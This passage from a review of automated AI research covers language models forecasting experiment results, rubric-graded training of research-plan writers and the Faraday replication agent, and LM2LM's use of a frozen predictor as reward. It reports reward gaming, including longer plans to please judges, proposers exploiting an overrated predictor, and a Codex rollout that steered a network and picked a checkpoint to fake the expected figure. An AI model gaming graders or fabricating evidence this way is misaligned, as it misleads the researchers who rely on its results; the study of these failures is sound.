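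Records from other environments also improved the forecasts, though less. Wang and colleagues forecast 71 changes in each of five environments for training small language models, using 244 records from the other four. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. It rose in all five environments, but in two the 95% interval for the improvement included zero.

The nearest-neighbour predictor did badly on this test, with an average correlation of 0.36. Its forecast for a variant of Muon, a recent optimiser, shows one reason. Similar changes had mostly helped in the environments that supplied the records, so the predictor forecast an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text). But the target environment, Nanochat, already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, had predicted that the variant would make it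 worse by 0.035.

So a record is useful only to a forecaster that can tell whether the circumstances it was made in still apply. Wang and colleagues don't report what Opus 5 predicted for this variant after reading the records. Across all the Nanochat changes, though, the records improved its forecasts, raising its correlation from 0.57 to 0.71.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Wang and colleagues also had each forecaster choose three of 16 candidate changes. They measured regret, the gap between the best of the 16 and the best of the three chosen. Records from the same environment cut Opus 5's regret by an average of 58%, and records from other environments cut it by 52%.

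These percentages look less impressive in absolute terms. When the records came from other environments, the average regret was:

- 0.0111 bits per byte for random choices
- 0.0025 for Opus 5 without records
- 0.0012 for Opus 5 with records

Most of the benefit came from using the model at all. The records added a further improvement of 0.0013, which is smaller than the variation in score from retraining the same starting model with different random seeds (a standard deviation of 0.0034 to 0.0057, depending on the environment). The improvement would therefore be hard to notice in a single experiment, but it could still be worthwhile over many rounds of research.

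Wang and colleagues simulated eight rounds of experiment selection on OLMo3-100M. In each round, the forecaster received 16 new candidates, chose three to run, and saw their results. After 24 experiments, forecasters that started with records from the same environment had found a best gain 15.8% larger than those that started with no records. For forecasters that started with records from other environments, the best gain was 11.6% larger than with no records.

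The starting records came from 244 experiments, ten times as many as the forecaster then chose. The improvement would hardly justify the expense of running those experiments specially, but using records that a laboratory already has from other work costs very little. Forecasting 16 candidates costs about $6, compared with about $127 for one typical experiment.

### Forecasts inside a working agent

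Wang and colleagues' simulation drew candidates from a fixed pool. A working agent instead writes new programs in response to its results, so a good early choice can lead to better candidates later.

Zheng and colleagues built ForeAgent by adding their forecaster to AIDE, the scaffold that searches over programs. ForeAgent proposes ten changes at a time, compares them using forecasts, and runs only one. Across five tasks, it beat about 6% more of the human competitors than AIDE did, and converged in a sixth of the time. But each task had only three runs. On one task both agents already beat every human, and on another ForeAgent did slightly worse than AIDE.

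Foster and colleagues ran a bigger test on 20 research tasks from AIRS-Bench, with ten runs per task and 24 hours on one GPU for each run. At each step, their agent wrote 15 candidate programs, a language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran the winner. In a second version, another agent first spent up to five minutes testing scaled-down versions of the candidates, for instance on part of the data.

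| How the agent chose | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By forecast | 0.711 |
| By forecast after short trials | 0.729 |
| By running every candidate, with the extra time not counted | 0.748 |

A score of 0 is the worst result by any agent on the benchmark, and 1 is the best published result when the benchmark came out. Forecasts alone closed about 42% of the gap between random choice and running everything, and short trials closed about 70%. With either kind of help, the agent reached the unaided agent's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24. But the evidence for an improvement is fairly weak. A run with either kind of help beat an unaided run about 59% of the time, and the 95% intervals only just exclude 50%.

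When short trials are possible, they seem to be a better choice than forecasting without them, because they apparently provide much of the information that a forecaster lacks. On the 1,000 pairs, five-minute trials were 78.5% accurate and four-hour trials 84.0%. Without trials, the best single language model reached 67.4%, and a combination of three models reached about 69%.

### Experiments that these studies leave out

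All four studies use small models or short runs. Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes. The language models that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch had at most about 190 million parameters, and the largest model they trained further had seven billion. None of the studies tests whether a model can predict which changes will still help in a much larger training run, where a wrong choice costs the most. The five-minute trials would also be least informative for such large runs, because some effects appear only late in training.

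The ideas are also mostly incremental. Bansal and colleagues asked for one self-contained change at a time, and Wang and colleagues measured every change against the same starting point. A new research direction may need several changes that do nothing individually, and a forecaster that judges each one separately would reject them all.

A more basic limitation is that every study uses an experiment's score as the measure of its value. Researchers often run experiments to explain a result. After finding that the new optimiser trains models faster, they might remove one component at a time to see which is responsible. A forecaster could correctly predict that most of these versions would score worse, but the team would still learn why the optimiser works by running them.

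For this purpose, the best experiment is often one whose result is hard to predict. An agent that ran only the ideas with the highest forecasts would have rejected the dog-breed change, which improved the score although both its proposer and the best forecaster expected it to do harm. It would also collect few results from ideas it expected to fail, so it would have little chance to discover that its expectations were wrong.

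## Training on rubric grades

A language model can grade a research plan against a rubric, and reinforcement learning can use the grade as a reward. Researchers have tried this on written plans and, more recently, on replications, where the agent also has to run experiments.

### Learning to write research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained models to write a plan of at most 750 words for a given research goal. They used language models to extract the goals and rubrics from published papers:

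1. Llama-4-Maverick, an open model, reads a paper and picks out up to three of its main insights.
2. For each insight, it describes the problem that the paper's authors faced before they had it, including any constraints. This description becomes the research goal.
3. It writes 15 rubric items that a valid plan should satisfy, along with a reference plan based on the paper.
4. Claude 4 Sonnet cuts each rubric to ten items, scores the candidates and keeps the best one from each paper.

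One goal is to develop an automatic way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. About half of its rubric items repeat requirements from the goal, such as the need for full automation. The rest cover features that aren't in the goal, such as a rule for when to stop editing.

During training, a frozen copy of the starting model grades the plans. The grader can read the rubric and the reference plan, while the model being trained reads only the goal. Checking a plan against the rubric is easier than writing a plan, so a model may be able to grade plans that it couldn't have written.

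The grader also applies seven general guidelines, which require, for example, that a plan be specific, well justified and economical. For each rubric item, it lists the guidelines that the relevant part of the plan violates, and the item counts as satisfied only if this list is empty. The reward is:

**reward = satisfied items / all items − 1 if the plan breaks the format rules**

A plan for testing the invented optimiser gets 0.7 if it satisfies seven of the ten rubric items. The same plan would get −0.3 if it ran to 760 words, because it would exceed the length limit. Without a limit, training produced much longer plans, because a longer plan touches on more items and language-model judges tend to favour length.

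*Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on agents that research open-ended questions, gives a more general formula, which is a weighted average like the one PaperBench uses for a branch. Without the penalty, Goel and colleagues' reward is the case where all the weights are equal and every score is 0 or 1.

### What experts thought of the plans

Goel and colleagues' main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. They trained separate versions on three sets of goals: 6,872 from machine learning conference papers, 6,573 from preprints in eight quantitative subjects, and a third set from medical papers. They used the GRPO algorithm with eight plans in each group.

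For the machine learning version, 25 experts compared plans the model wrote before and after training. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

| Question put to the experts | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Meets the goal's requirements better | 77.1% |
| Sounder investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
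| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that the model learned something experts value from the rewards. The average improvement was modest, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The 73.4% is a prediction, since nobody carried out the plans, and ideas that reviewers like can work less well than expected in practice.

Training seems to have made the plans more complicated because the grader was poor at judging cost. Goel and colleagues compared its scores with those of Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model that was not used to set the rewards. As training went on, the frozen grader's scores for economy rose while Claude's fell. The experts' 36.4% for feasibility suggests that Claude's scores were more accurate.

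The two graders' overall scores also diverged after about 120 training steps, so the researchers used the version from step 100. A developer training the strongest available model couldn't use this safeguard, because it would have no stronger grader. Goel and colleagues say such a developer would need human experts instead.

### Gains in other fields

In the other fields, Goel and colleagues relied on a jury of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They report relative improvements of 12–22% in their abstract and 10–15% in their results section. The version trained on medical papers improved by 15% on machine learning goals and 17.5% on preprint goals. On preprint goals, it did better than the version trained on preprints.

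A model is unlikely to learn much about machine learning from medical goals, so the transfer probably comes from general habits such as covering every requirement and adding controls. These habits are useful to a researcher, but they would also help a plan score well with any grader that uses a checklist. Experts reviewed plans only from the machine learning version, and the jury's verdicts on those plans agreed only weakly with the experts' (a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

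Experiments on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, show which parts of the method mattered. Claude 4 Sonnet graded the results.

| Training method | Rubric items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitating the reference plans | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, full method | 29.7% |
| The same, without the paper-specific rubric | 20.9% |
| The same, without the general guidelines | 19.8% |

Training the model to imitate the reference plans made it worse. It copied their style, down to the first word, and began to ignore explicit requirements. The reference plans were also rather vague and satisfied only 24.1% of the rubric items.

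The last two rows are less informative than they look, because Claude's grades depended on both the rubric and the guidelines. A model whose reward left out one of them was trained on less of what the test measured.

### Criteria that the question gives away

If a rubric repeats what the question says, a model can earn marks by paraphrasing the question. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this could happen by asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash whether it could infer each criterion from the question alone. The model could infer 31% of the criteria in Goel and colleagues' machine learning data and 34% in their preprint data.

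Some of this overlap is deliberate, because a good plan should respect the constraints in the goal. Under Goel and colleagues' guidelines, the grader is supposed to fail a plan that mentions a requirement without explaining how to meet it. Whether such a plan fails depends on how strict the grader is.

PaperGym reduces the overlap by taking the question from a paper's aim and background, and the reference answer from its method and experimental design, without the numerical results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes some criteria from the question alone and others from the question and answer together, then merges them and keeps the ten most important. The model could infer only 3.7% of the final criteria from the question.

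If the question leaves out the paper's method, the criteria may reward guessing that method. Suppose the question asks for a way to train small language models faster, and the paper's method is a new optimiser. A plan to put the training data in a better order might be just as promising, but it would fail any criterion about the optimiser. A rubric that never overlapped with the question could measure how closely a plan matches one paper instead of how good the plan is.

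### Using a rubric as hidden context

A single reward for a whole plan provides little information about which words to change. Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore use each rubric twice, first to guide the model token by token and then to compute a reward.

In the first stage, called on-policy self-distillation, a student and a teacher begin as the same model. The student reads only the question and writes a plan. The teacher reads the question, the rubric and the student's plan so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

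**loss = average over tokens of the difference between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities**

Suppose the student has written "First, we will tune the", and the rubric requires a well-tuned old optimiser. The teacher might give "old" a probability of 60% as the next word, while the student gives it 20%. Training then makes the student more likely to write "old" at that point, without anyone grading the finished plan.

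The second stage is GRPO. The reward gives 70% of the weight to the paper-specific criteria and 30% to general ones adapted from Goel and colleagues. A plan that satisfies six of ten specific criteria and half of the general ones gets:

**0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57**

The dataset covers 20,000 papers, and the main experiments used the roughly 10,000 from computer science. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3.

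| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 29.7 | 33.7 |
| Imitating the reference answers | 23.1 | 30.3 | 32.8 |
| Teacher stage only | 25.3 | 32.1 | 35.8 |
| GRPO only | 22.5 | 31.8 | 35.9 |
| Teacher stage, then GRPO | 27.8 | 34.8 | 38.6 |

GRPO alone hardly helped the smallest model, perhaps because few of its early plans were good enough to learn from. The combined method had more training steps than either stage alone in this comparison, but it also performed best when Wang, Lu and colleagues trained the smallest model for 400 steps with each method. In that test, performance with the teacher stage alone peaked at about 200 steps and then declined. Reversing the order, with GRPO before the teacher stage, was also less effective.

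It is less clear that reducing the overlap between questions and criteria helped. In one experiment with only the teacher stage, criteria written from the question alone produced better models than criteria based on the reference answer (13.2 versus 12.3 on the benchmark for new methods), and using both gave 14.2. But this experiment had no reward to exploit, so it doesn't test the danger the researchers had in mind.

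The benchmark results also depend heavily on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote the PaperGym rubrics, measured the overlap and graded all the answers. On Goel and colleagues' machine learning benchmark, the largest trained model improved from 20.3 to 23.5, while GPT-5.1 scored 61.7. So the method improves small models' plans, at least as graded by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but hasn't made them competitive with leading models on this task.

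### Sixty minutes to recreate a figure

Neither of these projects required a model to carry out its plan, but in Falck and colleagues' Replica task, the agent has to run experiments and produce a figure from a published paper.

The 310 tasks come from 100 well-known papers. The 242 training tasks are drawn from machine learning papers published between 1990 and 2026, and the 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to sciences such as chemistry and weather forecasting. Gemini 2.5 Pro finds a results figure and removes it from the paper, and a person then checks the task.

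The agent gets the rest of the paper, the figure's caption, an internet connection and one-seventh of an H200 GPU for 60 minutes. It is not allowed to download the original paper or use code written for it. Most modern experiments are too large for this budget, so the agent often has to design a smaller version that still tests the same claim.

Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each figure. It doesn't see the figure itself, which discourages it from writing criteria about exact numbers or formatting. The rubric has five dimensions:

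- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes
- whether the agent made good use of its time and computing power
- whether the agent followed the rules and reported its work honestly

Each rubric describes the work that would earn different scores. One rubric covers a comparison of two kinds of LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. One kind has extra "peephole" connections, which feed the memory's contents to the parts that control it. On the third dimension, an agent gets 0 if it trains only one kind, and about 0.5 if it trains both but leaves out one of the peephole connections. An agent can get full marks with fewer repeats than the paper used, as long as it makes the full comparison.

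The judge is GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's Codex coding tool. It has ten minutes to examine the agent's code, figure and complete record of actions. It can rerun the code, and it also sees the original figure. It scores each dimension from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average of these scores.

For the later part of training, Falck and colleagues had the judge grade every rollout three times and averaged the scores. If the errors are independent, averaging cuts the error variance to a third. With ten tasks per training step and eight rollouts per task, each step requires 240 gradings, or up to 40 hours of judging, though many of the gradings can run at the same time.

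### Credit for each turn

Standard GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. A Replica rollout can contain many turns, and in each turn the agent reasons and then uses a tool. One good early decision may deserve most of the credit, but GRPO would reward a pointless file search in the same rollout just as strongly.

Falck and colleagues ask the judge to spread credit over the turns. They scale its weights so that the average weight per token is 1:

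**sum of (weight × tokens in the turn) = total tokens**

Then they multiply the rollout's advantage by each turn's weight. The table shows this calculation for an attempt at the invented optimiser paper, where the whole rollout has an advantage of +0.5.

| Turn | Tokens | Judge's weight | Scaled weight | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides to tune both optimisers equally | 200 | 0.6 | 2.31 | +1.15 |
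| Has the comparison run | 300 | 0.3 | 1.15 | +0.58 |
| Writes up the results | 500 | 0.1 | 0.38 | +0.19 |

The weights give the first decision nearly half of the total training signal, although it has only a fifth of the tokens. Without them, half of the signal would go to the write-up because it is the longest turn.

Each turn's weight needs to reflect how much that turn affected the outcome, for better or worse. If the judge gave the highest weights to the best turns in a failed rollout, training would discourage those turns most, because the advantage would be negative.

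Falck and colleagues tested the turn weights by restarting training from a late checkpoint with and without them. The average reward rose steadily with the weights, but training collapsed after about 50 steps without them. Earlier training had run without the weights until step 491 of 659, so the test shows that they stabilised the final stage but not that such training always needs them.

### A small model that directs a larger one

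Falck and colleagues used these rewards to train Faraday, an agent based on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. They instructed Faraday to leave all the coding to Codex. Faraday chooses which experiments to run, gives Codex instructions, examines the results and decides what to do next.

For most of the training, Codex ran on the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini and each task lasted 30 minutes. The final stages used GPT-5.5 and 60 minutes per task. A partly trained Faraday that had worked only with GPT-5.4 mini scored higher when the researchers gave it GPT-5.5 instead, so its skills carried over to a better coding agent. Qwen trained without a coding agent did worse at the same stage of training, and the run collapsed after about 300 steps.

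One task, based on a figure in a 2002 paper, shows what directing Codex can involve. The figure shows LSTMs that have learned to produce a regular square-shaped signal. The researchers compared a Faraday rollout with one by Codex alone. In both, the network failed to learn at first. Faraday's coding agent then tried to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. In the other rollout, Codex chose starting weights and added training objectives that steered the network towards the expected signal, then picked a saved version that happened to show it.

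Both attempts produced a plausible figure, but only Faraday's was fair evidence that the network could learn the task. The same coding model proposed a shortcut in both, so the difference came from Faraday's supervision.

Falck and colleagues chose this example from the rollouts where Faraday had the largest lead, so it may not be typical. Across the training tasks, Faraday scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 for implementing the paper's method and for integrity. It scored higher for the depth of its experiments, support for the claim and resemblance to the original figure. These results are hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of Faraday as generally more rigorous than the leading models, at least compared with Claude.

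### How much the wins show

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. Every agent made eight attempts at each task. If the three agents were equally good, each would come first about a third of the time, so 60% is a clear lead. Faraday's average margins on the test tasks were modest, at 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5.

The 73% is weak evidence of general ability, because Faraday had been trained on those tasks and the other two agents hadn't. The 60% comes from unfamiliar papers in other fields, which rules out simple memorisation of the training tasks. But the format, time limit and judge were the same as in training. Faraday had hundreds of training steps to learn what this judge rewards, while the other agents had only the task instructions.

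Another difficulty is that GPT-5.5 running in Codex was the judge, one of the competitors and the coding agent that Faraday directed. If it tends to favour code like its own, that would help both Faraday and the Codex competitor against Claude, but it would not explain why Faraday beat Codex.

Falck and colleagues tested whether better instructions could close the gap. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 studied Codex's attempts and the judge's feedback, then rewrote Codex's prompt. Codex made eight attempts at each of ten training tasks per round, for a total of 1,920 attempts. The final prompt warned against many specific faults, such as submitting with 40 minutes left, but it did not meaningfully improve Codex's score.

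So Faraday's advantage comes from more than tips about the judge that anyone could write down. But training on thousands of rewards can teach a model preferences of the judge that a prompt doesn't capture, or that another model doesn't follow reliably. The test also left out Claude, the stronger competitor.

Before training, Qwen was the weakest agent tested, even though it could already direct Codex, so the training made a large difference to its scores. Some of Faraday's lead may still come from dividing the work between two models. Testing how well Claude or GPT-5.5 could direct a separate coding agent would help show how much.

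Human judgements offer some support. Experts compared the agents on 41 cases where the judge put Faraday far ahead, and ranked it first in 29. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether experts would prefer it on an average task. For four papers, the original authors also looked at one replication each. Their comments were mixed, including praise for the design of a small test task and the criticism that "the problem selected is probably too easy".

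The evidence supports only the claim that training with rubric rewards can teach a small model to direct replications that score better with the same judge, even on papers from new fields. Showing that the replications are better by other standards would require experts, or a judge from a different developer, to grade a random sample of the test attempts.

### From replication to original research

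Falck and colleagues see replication as a first step towards original research. They argue that the skills an agent uses to fill in a paper's missing details may also allow it to design its own experiments. They also point out that many human researchers begin by replicating known results. A trainer could then set tasks that specify less and less.

Replica supports this argument better than PaperBench does. An agent with an hour and a fraction of a GPU has to work out which parts of an experiment matter. For the optimiser paper, for instance, it might have to choose between a smaller model and a shorter run, and the shorter run could hide a benefit that appears late in training. Researchers make similar choices whenever they plan a pilot study.

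As in other replication tasks, however, the agent knows what result to expect, and its instructions allow it to use the rest of the paper to check and improve its figure. In the LSTM task, Faraday had good reason to keep looking for a better way to train the network because the paper reported that one existed. In original research, an agent would not know in advance whether there was a better way to find.

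The comparison with human careers doesn't provide much evidence either. People who replicate results early in their training also read widely, talk to other researchers and see projects fail, so it is hard to tell how much of their later skill comes from replication.

Falck and colleagues tested the argument with 20 altered tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two versions of a figure task from each of ten papers, half of them from the training set. In one version, the claim stays the same but the data or environment changes, for example from images of handwritten digits to images of clothing. In the other, the claim changes, usually to its opposite. Claude rewrote the paper and the reference figure to match. Faraday's average score was higher than Codex's on 19 of the 20 tasks.

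If the tasks were independent and the two agents equally good, a split this uneven would almost never happen by chance. But the researchers compared Faraday only with Codex, and nobody checked the judge's scores on these tasks against human opinion. They say that Faraday innovates better only "in a weak sense" and that the claim needs more validation.

The reversed claims are a more serious problem, because many of them are probably false. The original paper on Adam, a widely used optimiser, showed that training without a correction step becomes unstable at some settings. The altered paper claims the step is unnecessary. A careful agent should find the instability and report that the altered paper is wrong. An agent that chose only settings where training is stable would produce a figure closer to the fictional one in the altered paper.

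It is unclear which of these agents the judge would prefer. The rubrics published by Falck and colleagues give some credit for honestly reporting a mismatch, but they also reward agreement with the claim and resemblance to the reference figure. A high score on a reversed claim could therefore mean either that an agent did good science or that it made a false result look true.

The tasks with new data are a better test, because the agent can't simply recall the published figure and the claim may well hold. But the agent still receives the question, the method and the expected answer, so these tasks show at most that Faraday can adapt an experiment to a new setting.

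A different scoring rule could make the reversed claims a stronger test. An agent would receive either the original paper or the altered one, without being told which, and decide whether the claim is true. Researchers could establish the answer beforehand by running the experiments at full scale. An agent that had only learned to make figures match would accept too many false claims.

A similar problem will arise if Falck and colleagues expand the task set. They estimate that three large machine learning conferences could supply 36,000 tasks a year, but some of the published results won't replicate. They have largely avoided this so far by choosing well-known, highly cited papers. They say a broader selection would require agents that test and report failures honestly, and judges that can recognise when a result really doesn't replicate.

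## Training on predicted experiment outcomes

The most direct reward for a research proposal is the improvement it produces when someone tries it. If the proposal changes how a language model is trained, measuring that improvement requires training a model, and reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of such measurements. Some researchers therefore run only a small share of the experiments and use an outcome predictor for the other rewards.

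### The cost of real runs

Lin and colleagues estimate the cost for a fairly ordinary training set-up of 100 updates, each with 32 starting situations and eight proposals per situation:

**100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600 experiments**

**25,600 × 45 GPU-hours = 1,152,000 GPU-hours**

At their price of $14.21 per GPU-hour, this comes to over $16 million. The 45 hours is for one of their larger experiments. The 300 experiments they ran to collect data averaged 14 GPU-hours, and at that average the total would be about $5 million.

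Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, trained on real runs at a smaller scale. They used GRPO to train the open model Qwen3-30B to propose changes to two programs: one that trains a small language model from scratch and one that trains an existing model on mathematics. Another language model wrote the code for each idea. For the first program, running one batch of 128 ideas required 1,024 GPUs.

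The average reward rose on both tasks, but the best reward in each batch did not. On the first task, the reward was 1 divided by the model's loss, or zero if the experiment failed. The average rose from 0.194 to 0.246, while the unmodified program would have earned 0.307. If every idea that ran had earned the same reward as that program, an increase in the share of ideas that ran from 63% to 80% would have produced the same rise. Qwen3 may have learned mainly to propose ideas that run.

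Its proposals also became repetitive. The number using one of two simple changes, swapping one kind of normalization layer for another or averaging saved copies of the model's weights, rose from 51 of 128 at the start to 119 by the end. Si and colleagues briefly tried penalising similar ideas but saw no clear benefit. They had more success without training the proposer. When they showed Claude Opus 4.5 the results of earlier experiments and asked for new ideas, it cut the time needed to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, compared with a human record of 2.1 minutes.

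### How LM2LM sets its rewards

Lin and colleagues' method, LM2LM, replaces most of the real runs with forecasts. It uses a proposer, which is the model in training, and an outcome predictor, which never changes its weights. The proposer is Qwen3.8-27B and the predictor is OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Each task specifies a type of language model, its size, a training budget and a standard recipe to improve on. Training works as follows:

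1. The researchers run 100 proposals on the training tasks. These proposals and their measured gains go into the predictor's prompt, as in Wang and colleagues' forecasting study.
2. The proposer reads a task and up to eight earlier proposals with their results, then writes eight new proposals.
3. The predictor forecasts the gain from each proposal, meaning how far it would lower the model's loss compared with the standard recipe.
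4. The software turns the forecasts into rewards, and a variant of GRPO updates the proposer.
5. After steps 16, 40 and 64 of the 96 training steps, another model implements about 30 of the highest-rated recent proposals. The researchers run them and add the results to the predictor's prompt. They call this calibration.

The forecasts need some adjustment before they can serve as rewards, because a typical gain on one task may be ten times larger than on another. The software divides each forecast by a scale for its task, based on the random variation between training runs and the spread of earlier forecasts. It then limits the result to between −6 and 6:

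**reward = predicted gain / task scale, clipped to ±6**

A proposal that can't be implemented scores −6. One that repeats an earlier experiment scores one point below the worst valid proposal in its group, even if it is predicted to do well. A proposal gets a small bonus if few others in its group take the same approach.

Suppose the scale for a task is 0.004 bits per byte. The table shows a shortened group of five proposals and leaves out the bonus. Their average reward is 0.1, and each proposal's advantage is its reward minus this average.

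| Proposal | Predicted gain | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the new optimiser | 0.010 | 2.5 | +2.4 |
| Use the new optimiser and a longer warm-up | 0.040 | 6 (clipped from 10) | +5.9 |
| Use smaller batches | −0.002 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Repeat an earlier experiment | Not used | −1.5 | −1.6 |
| Make a change that can't be implemented | None | −6 | −6.1 |

Without the clipping, the second proposal would have had an advantage of more than 9 on the strength of one extreme forecast.

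The proposer also needs many different histories to train on, and 100 real records don't provide enough. As training continues, Lin and colleagues add the proposer's earlier proposals to these histories, with predicted gains in place of measured ones. A wrong prediction can therefore mislead the proposer twice, first as a reward and later as a result in the history.

### Gains on held-out tasks

The 10 test tasks come from the same families of language models as the 40 training tasks, but differ in size or training budget. Lin and colleagues created 78 test situations from the test tasks, each with a history of real results. Each system wrote four proposals per situation, and the researchers ran every proposal.

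Of these situations, 60 involve autoregressive models, which generate one token at a time, and 18 involve diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds. The average gains below are in thousandths of a bit per byte for autoregressive models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models. Both are similar measures of prediction error.

| Proposer | Autoregressive: average gain | Did harm | Diffusion: average gain | Did harm |
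|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 | 59.7% |
| The same, with 300 real records in its prompt | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 | 13.9% |
| The same, trained to imitate the successful proposals in those records | −22.95 | 66.5% | −3.72 | 52.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 | 38.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol, with 300 real records in its prompt | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained with LM2LM | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 | 7.6% |

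LM2LM had the highest average gain on both kinds of model, but 39.2% of its proposals for autoregressive models produced a worse model than the standard recipe did. That share was higher than for GPT-6 Sol with records. A laboratory would still have to test each proposal before adopting it.

LM2LM's autoregressive average depends heavily on the Qwen3 family, which supplies 12 of the 60 situations but nearly four-fifths of LM2LM's total gain. Without Qwen3, LM2LM's average is 4.42, compared with 3.09 for the next-best system. LM2LM beat GPT-6 Sol (with records) in 51.7% of the autoregressive situations, so its lead comes from larger wins rather than more frequent ones. On NanoChat, a family whose standard recipe is hard to improve, LM2LM's average gain was negative, and it lost to GPT-6 Sol (with records) in all 17 situations.

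GPT-6 Sol seems more useful as a predictor than as a proposer. With 200 records in its prompt, its autoregressive proposals had an average gain of −0.70. As the predictor, with a different set of records that also grew to 200, it helped train a smaller model whose proposals had an average gain of 17.06. Some of what the smaller model learned was presumably GPT-6 Sol's knowledge of machine learning, but imitation alone can't explain the results, because the smaller model's proposals had larger average gains than GPT-6 Sol's.

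### An unfamiliar model family

Lin and colleagues also trained a version of LM2LM without any Qwen3 tasks or records. On the 12 Qwen3 situations, its proposals had an average gain of 53.72, compared with 21.63 for GPT-6 Sol with records from the other families. The version trained with Qwen3 tasks had an average gain of 67.58, so most of the skill transferred to Qwen3 without training on Qwen3 tasks.

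This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The 12 situations come from just two tasks, and Qwen3 shares its training data and evaluation with OLMo-3, which remained in the training set. Qwen3 was also the autoregressive family with the most room for improvement. Leaving out NanoChat, where some changes have the opposite effect, would have tested transfer more strictly.

### The cost of 200 runs

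LM2LM used 200 real runs, 100 before training and 100 for calibration. These runs and the forecasts cost about $40,100. Training the proposer cost another $16,100, for a total of about $56,100. Collecting the 300 records for the untrained models cost $60,000.

Forecasts accounted for about $860 of LM2LM's total cost, or roughly 3.5 cents for each of the about 25,000 proposals in training. A real run cost $196 on average. Nearly all of the money went to real runs and training the proposer, so free forecasts would barely reduce the total.

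The totals leave out the cost of generating and implementing proposals. GPT-6 Sol with no records also had a positive average gain without this expense, so spending $56,100 is worthwhile only if a laboratory expects to use the trained proposer many times.

### How training made the predictor unreliable

Language models can predict experiment results fairly well when no other model is being trained to get high forecasts from them. The best model in Bansal and colleagues' study predicted the direction of a change correctly 82% of the time. Lin and colleagues tested what happens with such training. They compared LM2LM with a version whose predictor kept the same 100 records throughout, and extended both to 128 steps. At several points they ran four new proposals in each of the 60 autoregressive test situations and compared the results with the forecasts.

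| Measure | Fixed records, step 16 | Fixed records, step 128 | With calibration, step 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of proposals ranked correctly | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Proposals correctly placed above or below their group's average | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

With fixed records, the predictor's pairwise accuracy fell well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. By step 128, 55% of the proposals that training encouraged were worse than their group's average, up from 18% at step 16. With calibration, pairwise accuracy stayed at 0.61 or above throughout.

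The fixed predictor became less accurate because the proposals changed, while its weights and records stayed the same. Training encourages a bad proposal that the predictor overrates just as much as a good one that it rates correctly, while bad proposals with low ratings become rare. Overrated bad proposals therefore make up a growing share of what remains, and they often have the highest ratings. More generally, optimising an imperfect measure makes it less reliable.

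One change to NanoChat, which altered the number of tokens the model processes before each optimiser update, shows how this happened. None of the original 100 records covered the change. The predictor gave it a reward of between 0.7 and 1.25, but its real reward on the test situations was about −1.46. With fixed records, the share of proposals for NanoChat training tasks that included the change rose from around 30% to 79% by step 64.

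LM2LM's first calibration ran seven proposals that included the change, and five of them produced a worse model than the standard recipe. Once the predictor had these results, its average reward for the change fell to −1.66. The share of proposals that included the change peaked at 45% and fell to 8% by step 64. By step 96, LM2LM's average gain on NanoChat was −1.89, compared with −10.84 for the version with fixed records.

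Calibration also gives the predictor more records, so the comparison between fixed and calibrated records isn't entirely even. To separate out the effect of the extra records, Lin and colleagues trained a version with 200 fixed records, the original 100 plus 100 chosen at random. Its average autoregressive gain at step 96 was 14.76, not far below LM2LM's 17.06, although LM2LM did better in 70% of the situations. Much of the benefit of calibration at that stage may therefore come from having more data. But the larger fixed set can't adapt to new proposals either, so its disadvantage might grow with longer training.

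### Choosing which proposals to run

Calibration uses the highest-rated proposals because training is about to make them more common. If the predictor has overrated one, a real run can reveal the error before it affects many proposals. Errors about low-rated proposals do less immediate damage because the proposer will rarely suggest such proposals.

A random sample can easily miss a harmful change. If the 31 runs of the first calibration were spread evenly over the training tasks, about one in eight would involve NanoChat. If 30% of those included the harmful change, the chance that a random sample would miss it completely would be:

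**(1 − 1/8 × 0.3)^31 ≈ 31%**

This happened when Lin and colleagues tried random selection. The first calibration included no proposal with the change, and the share of NanoChat proposals that used it reached 80% before the second calibration's results brought the share down. By step 96, the harmful change had almost disappeared under both selection rules, but it had taken up much more of the training under random selection.

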